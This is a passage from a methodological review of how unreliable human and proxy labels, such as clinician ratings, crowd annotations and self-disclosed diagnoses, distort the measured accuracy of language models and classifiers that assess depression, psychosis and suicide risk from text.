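Suppose the scores on a depression scale vary for three reasons. Lasting differences between patients contribute a variance of 30, differences between interviews with the same patient contribute 10, and differences in how raters judge the same answers contribute 4. For two raters of one recording, the first two sources are shared, so the ICC is

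$$\frac{30+10}{30+10+4} = 0.91$$

For two raters who interview separately, only the lasting differences are shared:

$$\frac{30}{30+10+4} = 0.68$$

Training reduces the third source. If clinicians without research training have a variance of 14 instead of 4, both figures fall.

| | Trained raters | Clinicians without research training |
|---|---|---|
| One recording | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Separate interviews | 0.68 | 0.56 |

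The same scale can thus have a reliability of 0.91 or 0.56, depending on how researchers test it.

In *The Italian ICD-11 field trial*, which tested the World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, pairs of clinicians rated patients jointly and reached a kappa of 0.85 for schizophrenia. In the DSM-5 trials, where clinicians interviewed patients separately, the kappa was 0.46. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* attributes a similar gap to differences in method, but also cites a meta-analysis in which the type of interview and the manual did not explain why kappas varied between studies. Trial design therefore probably explains much of the gap, but this has not been proven.

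Changes in the patients probably explain only part of the low agreement in the DSM-5 trials. The two interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, as Narrow, Clarke and colleagues (2013) report in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. Patients rated their own symptoms before each interview, and the ICCs for their two sets of depression ratings were above 0.6. Some patients may have remembered their earlier answers, but the result suggests that most were about as depressed at the second interview as at the first. Agreement between clinicians was low even though they could see a summary of these self-ratings before they began.

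### The same words, different diagnoses

Doctors often disagree even when they read the same case. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was not significantly higher among psychiatrists than among trainees, or among doctors with over 15 years of experience than among beginners.

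The disagreement was concentrated in a few cases. For the patient with depression, 88% of the doctors chose a depressive disorder. For one case designed to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. Many doctors seem to have focused on the obsessions and given too little weight to signs of psychosis.

Boberg and colleagues suggest that agreement in ordinary practice is probably lower than 0.48, because their doctors all had the same carefully selected information. That is plausible for similar patients, but four of the nine cases were on the schizophrenia spectrum, where agreement was worst. Agreement might be higher in a clinic that mostly sees straightforward depression. The doctors also weren't instructed to work through the diagnostic criteria, and doing so might have raised agreement.

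### Drift and entry thresholds

A rater's standards can change over months of work, which researchers call rater drift. A clinician who spends a year on a ward for severe depression may start to give outpatients lower scores. Repeated interviews cannot isolate drift, because the patients may also have changed. A better test is to have raters rescore old recordings, mixed in with new ones so that the raters don't know which are which.

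Drug trials can also inflate scores at entry, because the usual threshold of 20 on the Hamilton scale gives clinicians who need to fill places a reason to round up. If a patient who should score 18 gets a 20 at entry and an accurate 18 a month later, the patient seems to have improved by 2 points without any change in symptoms. A model that gave 18 both times would be right but would appear to underrate the patient at entry. Researchers can check for this by giving recordings to raters who know neither the entry threshold nor when each interview took place.

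### The right comparison for a model

A model that reads a transcript works from the same answers as the clinician who asked the questions, so the fair human comparison is a second clinician who rates the same interview without seeing the first one's scores. If the second clinician also has only the transcript, the comparison tests how well the model interprets words. If the second clinician watches a video instead, the comparison also includes the effect of not having the patient's face and voice. Three psychiatrists who read the same notes, or annotators who read the same posts, also share a text, so their agreement cannot show what a separate interview would have found.

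The BPRS study needs a different comparison, because its clinicians assessed patients separately from the recorded interviews. The model's agreement with those assessments should be compared with the agreement reached by clinicians who fill in the BPRS from the interview transcripts. Chen and colleagues recommend that several clinicians rescore some of the transcripts, which would make this comparison possible.

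Choosing the wrong comparison can reverse the conclusion. In the invented example with trained raters, a model with an ICC of 0.80 would do better than a second clinician who interviewed the patient on another day (0.68), but worse than one who rated the same recording (0.91). The first comparison unfairly favors the model, because it did not have to conduct its own interview.

The DSM-5 trials also provide a rough benchmark for agreement among Lin's language models. With a kappa of 0.28 and a prevalence of 30%, two clinicians would disagree about major depression in 30% of patients. Pairs of configurations from the 44 that Lin chose as clinically sensible disagreed about 31% of participants on average. The tasks differed, because Lin's models predicted whether a questionnaire score reached 10. But each clinician conducted a separate interview, while the models were all given the same one,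 which should have made agreement easier.

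## Labels from annotators and from online self-disclosure

Clinicians who disagree about a patient have usually spoken to that patient or heard an interview. Most online posts come from people nobody has assessed, so researchers have to label the posts from the text. Some hire crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to compare each post with a list of symptoms. Others ask psychologists or psychiatrists to read the posts. Researchers can also get proxy labels by using software to search for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with depression" or to collect the members of a support forum.

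Proxy labels make very large datasets possible, but more posts do not help if the labels are wrong. The largest of the 45 datasets that Puspo and colleagues reviewed has 267,964 forum posts with labels from self-disclosure, while the interview datasets from clinics have between 78 and 1,025 entries.

### Rereading the PRIMATE posts

PRIMATE consists of 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for people seeking help with depression. Five crowd workers marked which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms each post showed. They seemed to agree well, with a kappa of 0.67 that rose to 0.85 after mental health professionals became involved. However, the paper introducing PRIMATE does not explain how the workers were trained or what the professionals did.

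In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024) trained six small language models on these labels. None detected loss of interest, a core symptom of depression, better than a rule that always answers "yes" (an F1 of about 0.64). To find out whether the labels were the cause, Sirts, who was also a clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts for this symptom.

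Sirts marked loss of interest as "mentioned" if the post brought it up without showing how long it had lasted or how strong it was, and as "answerable" if there was clear evidence. For example, a post saying that the writer has no drive to do anything counts as "mentioned", while one saying that the writer used to escape into hours of YouTube and no longer enjoys it counts as "answerable", because it shows that the interest was there before.

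The original labels agreed with the new ones barely more often than chance would predict. Kappa was 0.09 (9%) for "mentioned" and 0.03 (3%) for "answerable". The published accuracy, precision and recall correspond to roughly these counts:

| Loss of interest according to PRIMATE | Posts | "Mentioned" according to Sirts | "Answerable" according to Sirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 81 | 22 | 7 |
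| Absent | 89 | 16 | 5 |

Sirts found the symptom mentioned in 27% of the posts where PRIMATE listed it as present and 18% of those where it was listed as absent. The original label therefore barely predicts whether a post mentions the symptom. Most of the errors were false positives, and Sirts found no evidence of the symptom in at least 52 of the 81 posts labelled as showing it. Many of the mislabelled posts were closer to "inner tension", an item on the MADRS. In 18 of the 170 posts, the author was describing somebody else's symptoms.

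The new labels also changed how well a model scored. DistilBERT, one of the six models, had an F1 of 0.58 with the original labels, 0.42 with "mentioned" and 0.18 with "answerable". F1 tends to fall when a symptom is rarer, so it helps to compare these scores with those from always answering "yes", which would have been 0.65, 0.37 and 0.13. DistilBERT did worse than this rule with the original labels and slightly better with the new ones.

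The re-annotation has limits. Only one professional reread the posts, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed about loss of interest, which is hard to define. Milintsevich and colleagues also chose only posts on which DistilBERT had misjudged at least one of the nine symptoms. A model may seem to err where the label is wrong, so this choice could make PRIMATE look worse than it is. But it excluded only 30 of 200 randomly drawn posts, and even if all the labels on those 30 were correct, kappa for "mentioned" across the 200 would be at most about 0.28. The bigger limitation is that Sirts checked only loss of interest, which was picked because models had trouble with it. Labels for other symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts, may be much better.

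### Posts read by professionals

Later datasets have fixed only part of this problem. Many use professionals instead of crowd workers, which should prevent basic misunderstandings of a symptom, but professionals also disagree about what a post shows. For ANGST, a set of 2,876 Reddit posts, Hengle, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Still Not Quite There!*, had two psychologists independently decide whether each post indicated depression, anxiety, both or neither. A third psychologist settled the conflicts. Agreement between the first two, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62 for depression and 0.42 for anxiety. (Like kappa, this alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha.)

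Hengle and colleagues consider alpha values between 0.4 and 0.7 acceptable, but *DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023) cites 0.667 as the desirable minimum. Its annotators did not reach that either. A psychologist and two computer scientists judged whether 21,580 sentences from Reddit gave information about the author's state on one of 21 depression symptoms. For the first three symptoms, alpha was 0.32. The annotators then met to resolve ambiguities and relabelled the same sentences without the option "undecided", and alpha rose to 0.51. Over all 21 symptoms, it was 0.60. At least two annotators considered 4,531 sentences relevant, but all three agreed on only 2,471 of them.

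Because professionals' time is expensive, many labels come from a single annotator. In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had mental health professionals label Reddit posts for crises such as domestic violence, self-harm, and passive or active suicidal thoughts. Two of them labelled each post in the first three rounds of 60 posts each, and one annotator labelled each post after that.

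Only one of three statistics shows better agreement between the two annotators in the third round than in the first. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare categories than kappa, rose from 0.86 to 0.96, but average kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.63, and the overlap between the annotators' labels for a post was 0.76 in both rounds. Byun and colleagues take the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. But the number of possible labels had grown from 6 to 15, so most labels did not apply to most posts, and it is easy to agree that a rare label is absent.

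In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters agreed almost perfectly on the level of suicide risk in 20 posts, with a weighted kappa of 0.94 to 0.96. One rater labeled the other 496 posts. Each pair of raters differed on two or three of the 20 posts, and such a small sample cannot rule out disagreement on 30% of the rest.

### Self-disclosure tested on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether proxy labels can replace a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia. They collected three groups of Twitter users: 861 followers of a support organisation, 412 people who wrote that they had a diagnosis, and 153 whose self-reported diagnosis psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding posts. For each group, they trained a classifier to distinguish these users from similar users without the proxy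 label. They trained a fourth classifier on posts donated by 68 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 46 healthy volunteers. They then tested all four classifiers on another 20 patients and 9 volunteers.

| Source of the training label | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on the 29 new people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Volunteers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
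| Reports a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Reports a diagnosis, judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier trained on followers of a support organisation scored highest on data like its own training data and lowest on patients. Those followers probably include relatives, clinicians and campaigners, and the classifier relied on terms such as "stigma" and "mental health". It flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill. Results improved when psychiatrists checked the self-reports, but the classifier trained on the checked reports still flagged eight of the nine volunteers and missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

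With only 29 people in the test, the AUC of 0.51 has a rough 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.74. The proxy labels may also not fully explain the drop, because the first three classifiers were trained on Twitter posts, while 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook. The fourth classifier had the advantage of training data from the same platform and recruitment process as the test data. Ernala and colleagues checked that language was similar on the two platforms and found scores of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, where 1 means identical. But a similar measure gave 0.91 between patients and followers of the support organisation, and the classifier trained on those followers failed, so the check does not rule out an effect of the platform.

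Proxy labels are also a problem when researchers use them only to evaluate a zero-shot language model. If the people labelled positive are those who talk about mental illness, a model that treats such talk as a symptom will look accurate.

### Choosing which labels to keep or correct

Researchers sometimes discard posts that annotators found hard to label. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection*, started with DepTweet, a set of 40,191 tweets with severity labels and the annotators' confidence in them. To avoid ambiguous labels, they kept 1,566 tweets confidently labelled as depressed (confidence above 0.95) and an equal number confidently labelled as not depressed. They also replaced the severity levels with a yes-or-no label.

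Discarding 92% of the tweets makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the test easier, since the discarded tweets include the ones that annotators were unsure about. A rule that flags every tweet containing a word such as "depressed" or "depression" would classify 76% of the remaining tweets correctly. Suppose annotators are confident about 60 of 100 posts, and a model classifies 57 of those and 24 of the other 40 correctly. Its accuracy is 95% on the confident posts and 81% on all of them. A clinic would get accuracy closer to 81%, because it can't turn away patients whose severity is unclear.

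Correcting labels can also favour a model. In CRADLE Bench, the human labels for 131 of the 600 test posts differed from the labels given by GPT and Claude models. A psychologist reviewed these posts and kept or changed the original labels. Many of the changes may have been right, but the review could only raise these models' scores, because they already counted as wrong on all of these posts. The review did not cover posts where an annotator and the models had made the same mistake.

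Byun and colleagues do not report how many labels the psychologist changed, but their final results allow a rough estimate. GPT-5's labels differed from the final labels for 109 posts, and Claude Sonnet 4's differed for 107. If both models' labels had originally differed for all 131 posts, the psychologist must have changed at least 24 labels to match Claude's, which would have raised Claude's accuracy by at least 4 percentage points. A fairer review would include a random sample of undisputed posts and hide from the psychologist which labels differed from the models'.

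### Labels made by models

Some researchers use models to produce the labels. Hengle and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label 7,667 posts in addition to those the psychologists read. Byun and colleagues labelled 4,181 training posts by a majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training smaller models on these labels raised their agreement with the clinicians' labels on the test posts by up to 5.7 percentage points. Model-made labels are less risky for training than for testing, because a test with human labels can still reveal the errors.

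Models can also save annotators time by filtering out irrelevant text. When GPT-4 judged a sentence in the DepreSym collection irrelevant, the majority of the human annotators agreed 96% of the time. If people had read only the sentences GPT-4 judged relevant, they would have read 7,051 instead of 21,580, but they would have missed 14% of the relevant ones. These results are from 2023, and newer models may miss fewer.

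GPT-4 was less reliable when it accepted a sentence as relevant, though how much less depends on the rule for labeling the sentences. Its kappa was 0.57 when a sentence needed two annotators to count as relevant and 0.38 when it needed all three. The stricter rule changed 2,060 labels from relevant to irrelevant, and GPT-4 had accepted 1,620 of those sentences.

A model may label text more consistently than human annotators do, but consistent labels are not necessarily correct. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) tested GPT-4's consistency on 2,530 messages from people seeking advice from therapists. The task was to find cognitive distortions, biased habits of thought such as assuming that others disapprove. Like rating severity, this requires a judgement about the writer's mind from a short text. GPT-4's labels from five runs agreed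 with a kappa of 0.78, while two human annotators had given the same label only 34% of the time.

But a model can consistently give the wrong label. Given a message from a mother whose five-year-old daughter heard voices, GPT-4 concluded in 19 of 20 runs that the mother was taking undue responsibility for events. GPT-4o found no distortion in 18 of 20, so at least one model was usually wrong. Sharma and colleagues also showed three psychology experts 101 messages on which GPT-4 and the human annotators had disagreed, without revealing which label was whose. The experts split about evenly between the two, and their kappa with one another was only 0.20.

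Smaller models trained on GPT-4's labels predicted those labels better than models trained on human labels predicted human labels. Sharma and colleagues see this as a benefit of more consistent labels. The result shows that GPT-4's labels follow a pattern another model can learn, but they would also do so if GPT-4 made the same mistake every time.

### Conversations with chatbots

People now also describe their symptoms to chatbots, and companies want to know which conversations involve someone in serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot's response was desirable. They were not rating how ill the user was. If they judged half of the responses desirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they gave most responses the same verdict, kappa would be lower.

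OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It warns that detecting such rare conversations requires tolerating some false positives. Suppose 7 of 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system flags all 7. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it adds about 10 false cases to the 7 real ones.

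Newer studies have found lower agreement about chatbots' responses. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses to invented messages on eight aspects of safety and quality. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Much of the disagreement was systematic, with gaps of up to 1.69 points between raters on five-point scales. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by citing different priorities, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Averaging such ratings can produce a score that reflects none of the raters' views.

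In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was. Ratings of the same item correlated at 0.41 between two clinicians and at 0.49 between a clinician and a language model. A rater with steady standards can agree with inconsistent raters more than they agree with each other, so the higher correlation does not show that the model is a better judge. After two rounds of calibration, the three clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) who reviewed chatbot conversations about adolescents' mental health still disagreed about when a safety criterion applied (alpha 0.55).

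Labels for the user's condition are rarer. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), researchers prompted a model to play users with specified levels of suicide risk, and clinicians judged the risk from the conversations. As with acted patients, the intended risk level is known, but the model may not convey it.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a severity rating of real users. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology rated the severity of 94 messages that people had sent to chatbots. They chose the same level for 59 messages (a kappa of 0.51) and were within one level on 89. They also labelled each message's topic and the safety rules that applied. For 52 messages, they settled differences by a rule agreed in advance, under which one rater deferred to the other. Lyu and colleagues then recalculated their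 results with the deferring rater's labels, which reversed none of their conclusions but moved one model's rate of missed crisis resources by 9.8 percentage points.

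## What errors in the reference standard do to measured accuracy

All the labels described so far contain errors, whether they come from a clinical interview or a keyword search. These errors usually make a model look less accurate than it is, but if the model makes the same errors as the labels, it can look more accurate than it is. A single agreement figure does not show which has happened.

### Random errors in severity scores

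Suppose a clinician and a model both rate the severity of patients' depression, and both sets of scores are partly random. The clinician might have given a patient 14 instead of 16 on another day, and the model might have answered differently to a reworded prompt. Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 how far such errors lower a correlation, a result that Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, derive again:

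$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{model}}\times\rho_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the two sets of scores would have without random error, and each $\rho$ is a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If the true correlation is 0.80 and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the model and 0.70 for the clinician, the observed correlation is 0.80 × √0.56, or about 0.60.

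Errors in the clinician's ratings also inflate the model's measured error. If the two raters' errors are independent, their mean squares add, so a model with a root mean square error of 4 points appears to have an error of 5 when the clinician's error is 3 (16 + 9 = 25). A perfect model would still appear to have an error of 3 points.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for measurement error, but the corrected estimate is unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

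The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability the researcher enters. In the earlier invented example with trained raters, reliability was 0.91 for two raters of the same recording and 0.68 for separate interviews. If the model's reliability is 0.80, correcting an observed correlation of 0.60 gives 0.70 with the first figure and 0.81 with the second.

### Errors in yes-or-no labels

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients are depressed, and that a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Researchers compare it with a questionnaire that has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, close to the figures usually quoted for the PHQ-9. The model and the questionnaire make their errors independently.

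| | Questionnaire positive | Questionnaire negative |
|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 247 (238 depressed) | 93 (32 depressed) |
| Model negative | 115 (26 depressed) | 545 (4 depressed) |
| Total | 362 (264 depressed) | 638 (36 depressed) |

The researchers see only the totals in each cell, not who is really depressed, so they would report a sensitivity of 247/362 (68%) and a specificity of 545/638 (85%). Sensitivity falls more because 98 of the 362 people with a positive questionnaire are not depressed. The model correctly classifies 88 of them as not depressed, but each of those 88 counts as a missed case.

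If $p$ is the prevalence, $Se$ sensitivity and $Sp$ specificity, with $m$ for the model and $r$ for the reference standard, the apparent sensitivity is

$$\frac{p\,Se_m Se_r + (1-p)(1-Sp_m)(1-Sp_r)}{p\,Se_r + (1-p)(1-Sp_r)}$$

The same model and questionnaire therefore appear more or less accurate depending on how common the disorder is in a clinic. At a prevalence of 10%, apparent sensitivity is 43% and specificity 89%. At 50%, they are 79% and 80%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in simulations. A model that seems to miss more cases in primary care than in a psychiatric hospital may be equally accurate in both.

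In the original example, even a perfect model would have an apparent sensitivity of only 73% and an apparent specificity of 94%. It would agree with the questionnaire on 866 of the 1,000 patients, so 95% agreement would suggest that a model was reproducing the questionnaire's errors. *TamilEOT* (2026) makes the same point about a set of telephone recordings whose labels are an estimated 97.1% accurate. A model that scored much higher would have to be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes.

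### Errors that the model and the label share

Errors in the model's ratings and in the labels are rarely independent when both draw on the same information. A patient who hides symptoms on a questionnaire may also hide them in the interview. Leakage also makes the errors dependent if it lets a model repeat a clinician's mistaken opinion.

Suppose the model in the example still has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, but is wrong only about patients the questionnaire also gets wrong. The model's 30 missed cases are then among the questionnaire's 36, and its 70 false alarms are among the questionnaire's 98. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 92% and its apparent specificity to 99%, both above the true 90%.

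A model that copied the questionnaire would score 100% on both but classify only 87% of patients correctly. The first model classifies 90% correctly, although it agrees with the questionnaire on only 79%. Ranking the two models by agreement with the questionnaire would therefore put the less accurate one first.

Even moderate overlap in errors can inflate measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example with a test that detects 80% of infections and a reference that detects only half. If their errors are independent, the test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80%, but if their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, the measured sensitivity is 96%.

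Shared errors can raise correlations between severity scores as well. In the earlier example, lasting differences between patients contributed a variance of 30, differences between interviews 10 and the clinician's judgement 4. Suppose a model rates the transcript with an error variance of 10. Its correlation with the clinician who held the interview is

$$\frac{30+10}{\sqrt{(30+10+4)(30+10+10)}} = 0.85$$

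The model's correlation with a clinician who interviewed the same patients on another day is only 0.64, because the numerator no longer includes the 10. Its correlation with the patients' lasting severity is 0.77. The first comparison therefore overstates how well the model measures lasting severity, and this one understates it. If the aim is to rate severity on the day of the interview, part of the variance of 10 may be real change rather than error.

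### Whether a model can beat the human ceiling

A model can agree with human raters more closely than the raters agree with each other, although many researchers treat agreement between raters as the highest score a model can reach. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators applied the same rule to each case, but with a large element of chance. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators on new cases, while the annotators reached only 0.58 against each other. The model scored higher because it had learned the rule and always gave the more likely answer, without the annotators' random errors.

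The model could also score higher when the two annotators had somewhat different thresholds. It scored lower when they relied heavily on information it lacked. Rating from a transcript creates this problem whenever clinicians judge severity partly from a patient's facial expression or posture.

The attenuation formula gives the highest correlation a model's severity scores can reach with a clinician's. If clinicians' ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and contain only random error, two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.70, and each clinician's scores correlate at √0.70, or 0.84, with true severity. A perfect model would therefore correlate at 0.84 with one clinician. A model that correlated at 0.75 with one clinician would be more accurate than a single clinician, provided its errors were independent of the clinician's.

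In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) calculates this ceiling for data in which some items have more ratings, or more disagreement, than others. If the method works, the square of the ceiling should match the correlation between two rounds of rating. Cumlin split the raters of 4,974 speech clips in half to imitate two rounds. The squared ceiling from one half was 0.798, and the correlation between the halves was 0.801. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each.

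With one label per patient, researchers cannot use their own data to estimate how reliable the labels are or the ceiling this puts on measured accuracy. They also cannot tell a model that measures severity well from one that has learned one rater's habits. Models trained on recordings of brain activity seem to have learned such habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models exceeded the usual agreement between experts on a dataset labelled by one team, and attributes this to a model's ability to replicate that team's judgement.

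Very unreliable labels can also hide real differences in skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the certainty of labels falls to about 60%, experts and non-experts should both score about 60%. In its experiments, models that did clearly worse than humans on cases where the label was certain did better than humans where it was uncertain.

### Averages of several raters

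The earlier formula for the average of two ratings is a special case of the Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of $K$ raters, where $\rho$ is the reliability of one:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

If three clinicians each have a reliability of 0.70, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of their ratings a reliability of 2.1/2.4, or 0.88. As *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out, the formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable, with the same reliability and the same average correlation with one another.

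A more reliable label raises the measured agreement of every rater, model or human. An additional clinician's ratings should have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho\,\rho_K}$ with the average of $K$ clinicians' ratings, or 0.78 when $K = 3$. The table compares this correlation with those of two models.

| Reference standard | Reliability | One more clinician | Model with a 0.80 correlation with true severity | Perfect model |
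|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Average of three | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Average of five | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The imperfect model is slightly less accurate than a clinician in every row of the table. Its correlation of 0.75 with the average of three clinicians should be compared with 0.78, one clinician's correlation with the average of three others. Comparing it with 0.70, the correlation between two individual clinicians, would make the model look better than a clinician. The same caution applies to the CGI-S study by Li and colleagues, in which three psychiatrists rated each note. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses both of the table's human benchmarks, comparing its models with a typical extra rater and with an ideal one.

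*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter by reanalysing studies in which language models graded software documentation. In one study, six people had rated how well 400 short messages explained a change to a program. On the half of the messages where ratings differed by two points or more, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. But when the paper compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could have been due to chance.

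Choosing cases because the raters disagreed about them creates a second bias, since it guarantees low agreement among the raters but not between the raters and an outsider. On disputed summaries of Python code, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human raters by a wide margin. He and colleagues then put a human in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The human's apparent advantage was 0.39, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

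Lenz and colleagues' tie-breaker test has this feature too. When two clinicians disagree, at most one is right, so choosing between them at random is right at most half the time on average, which makes it a weak benchmark.

### Reliable labels for the wrong thing

Averaging ratings and correcting for random error do not help when raters agree on something other than what the researcher wants to measure. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowd workers. The model's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd workers. Both groups' averages were reliable (0.79 and 0.83 for coherence), so correcting for random error would leave the correlation with the crowd workers close to zero. The experts' ratings did not predict the crowd workers'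 ratings either.

The graduate students' ratings of World Trade Center responders pose a similar problem. They correlated at 0.44 with the PTSD questionnaire, and even if the questionnaire's reliability were as low as 0.70, correcting for that would raise the correlation only to 0.54. Averaging in ratings from more students with the same training would probably not help.

### Second opinions on disputed cases

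For CRADLE Bench, Byun and colleagues rechecked only the disputed labels, a method medical researchers call discrepancy analysis. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against it because it gives biased results.

The bias can be extreme, as it is for the model whose errors all overlap with the questionnaire's. That model disagrees with the questionnaire on 34 patients and is right about all of them. An expert who never makes a mistake would change all 34 labels to match the model. The model would then score 100%, although it is wrong about 100 patients. Nobody would review those patients, because the model and the questionnaire make the same errors on them.

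### Corrections for known error rates

If researchers know the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards. A method by Staquet and colleagues, one of two that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared, estimates the model's true sensitivity as

$$\frac{g\,Sp_r - b}{e - N(1-Sp_r)}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $g$ the number the model flags, $b$ the number flagged by the model but not the reference, and $e$ the number positive on the reference. For the two-by-two table above, this gives (340 × 0.86 − 93)/(362 − 140), which recovers the correct 90%.

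A cell test for precancerous lesions in people with HIV had a measured sensitivity of 65% when biopsy was assumed to be always correct. An earlier study had estimated biopsy's own sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. Adjusting for those error rates raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity to 89%.

However, small mistakes in the assumed error rates matter a lot. If researchers assumed that the questionnaire's specificity was 90% instead of 86%, they would estimate the model's sensitivity at 81%, and if they assumed 82%, they would get an impossible 102%. The method also requires the model's errors to be independent of the questionnaire's. For the model whose errors all overlap with the questionnaire's, it gives a sensitivity of 129%. That result is obviously wrong, but a milder overlap could produce a plausible figure that is too high.

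When the error rates are unknown but several experts have read the same material, their kappa may be enough to correct for their unreliable interpretations. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* presents a correction that uses kappa this way.

### Latent class models

A latent class model treats the patient's true condition as unknown and estimates it together with the error rates of all the tests. Suppose a language model, a questionnaire and a clinician each classify patients as depressed or not. Their answers can combine in eight ways, such as "yes, yes, no", and the frequencies of these combinations provide seven independent numbers. If the tests' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Researchers can then usually solve for all of them without assuming that any test is correct.

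Two tests provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so a model and a single label are not enough to estimate them all. Allowing for shared errors adds up to two unknowns per pair of tests, which is too many even for three tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes this problem and solves it for cancer screening by assuming, among other things, that the reference standard never gives a false positive, which would be hard to defend for depression.

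Asselineau, Perez and colleagues also warn, in a conference abstract on tests for a gut infection published in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, that different assumptions about shared errors can give different answers from the same data. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* explains that all the tests have to concern the same underlying condition. If the questionnaire and the language model both respond to general distress while the clinician applies the criteria for major depression, the estimated "true condition" may be distress, and the clinician will look inaccurate.

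Researchers have applied the same idea to annotators since 1979. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes the original method, which estimates each annotator's reliability along with the correct labels, and later versions that also estimate each item's difficulty. These methods can give less weight to a careless annotator, but they can't detect a misconception that most annotators share.

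### Tests for replacing a rater

A clinic may only need to know whether a model would do as well as another human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. The model passes if it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost.

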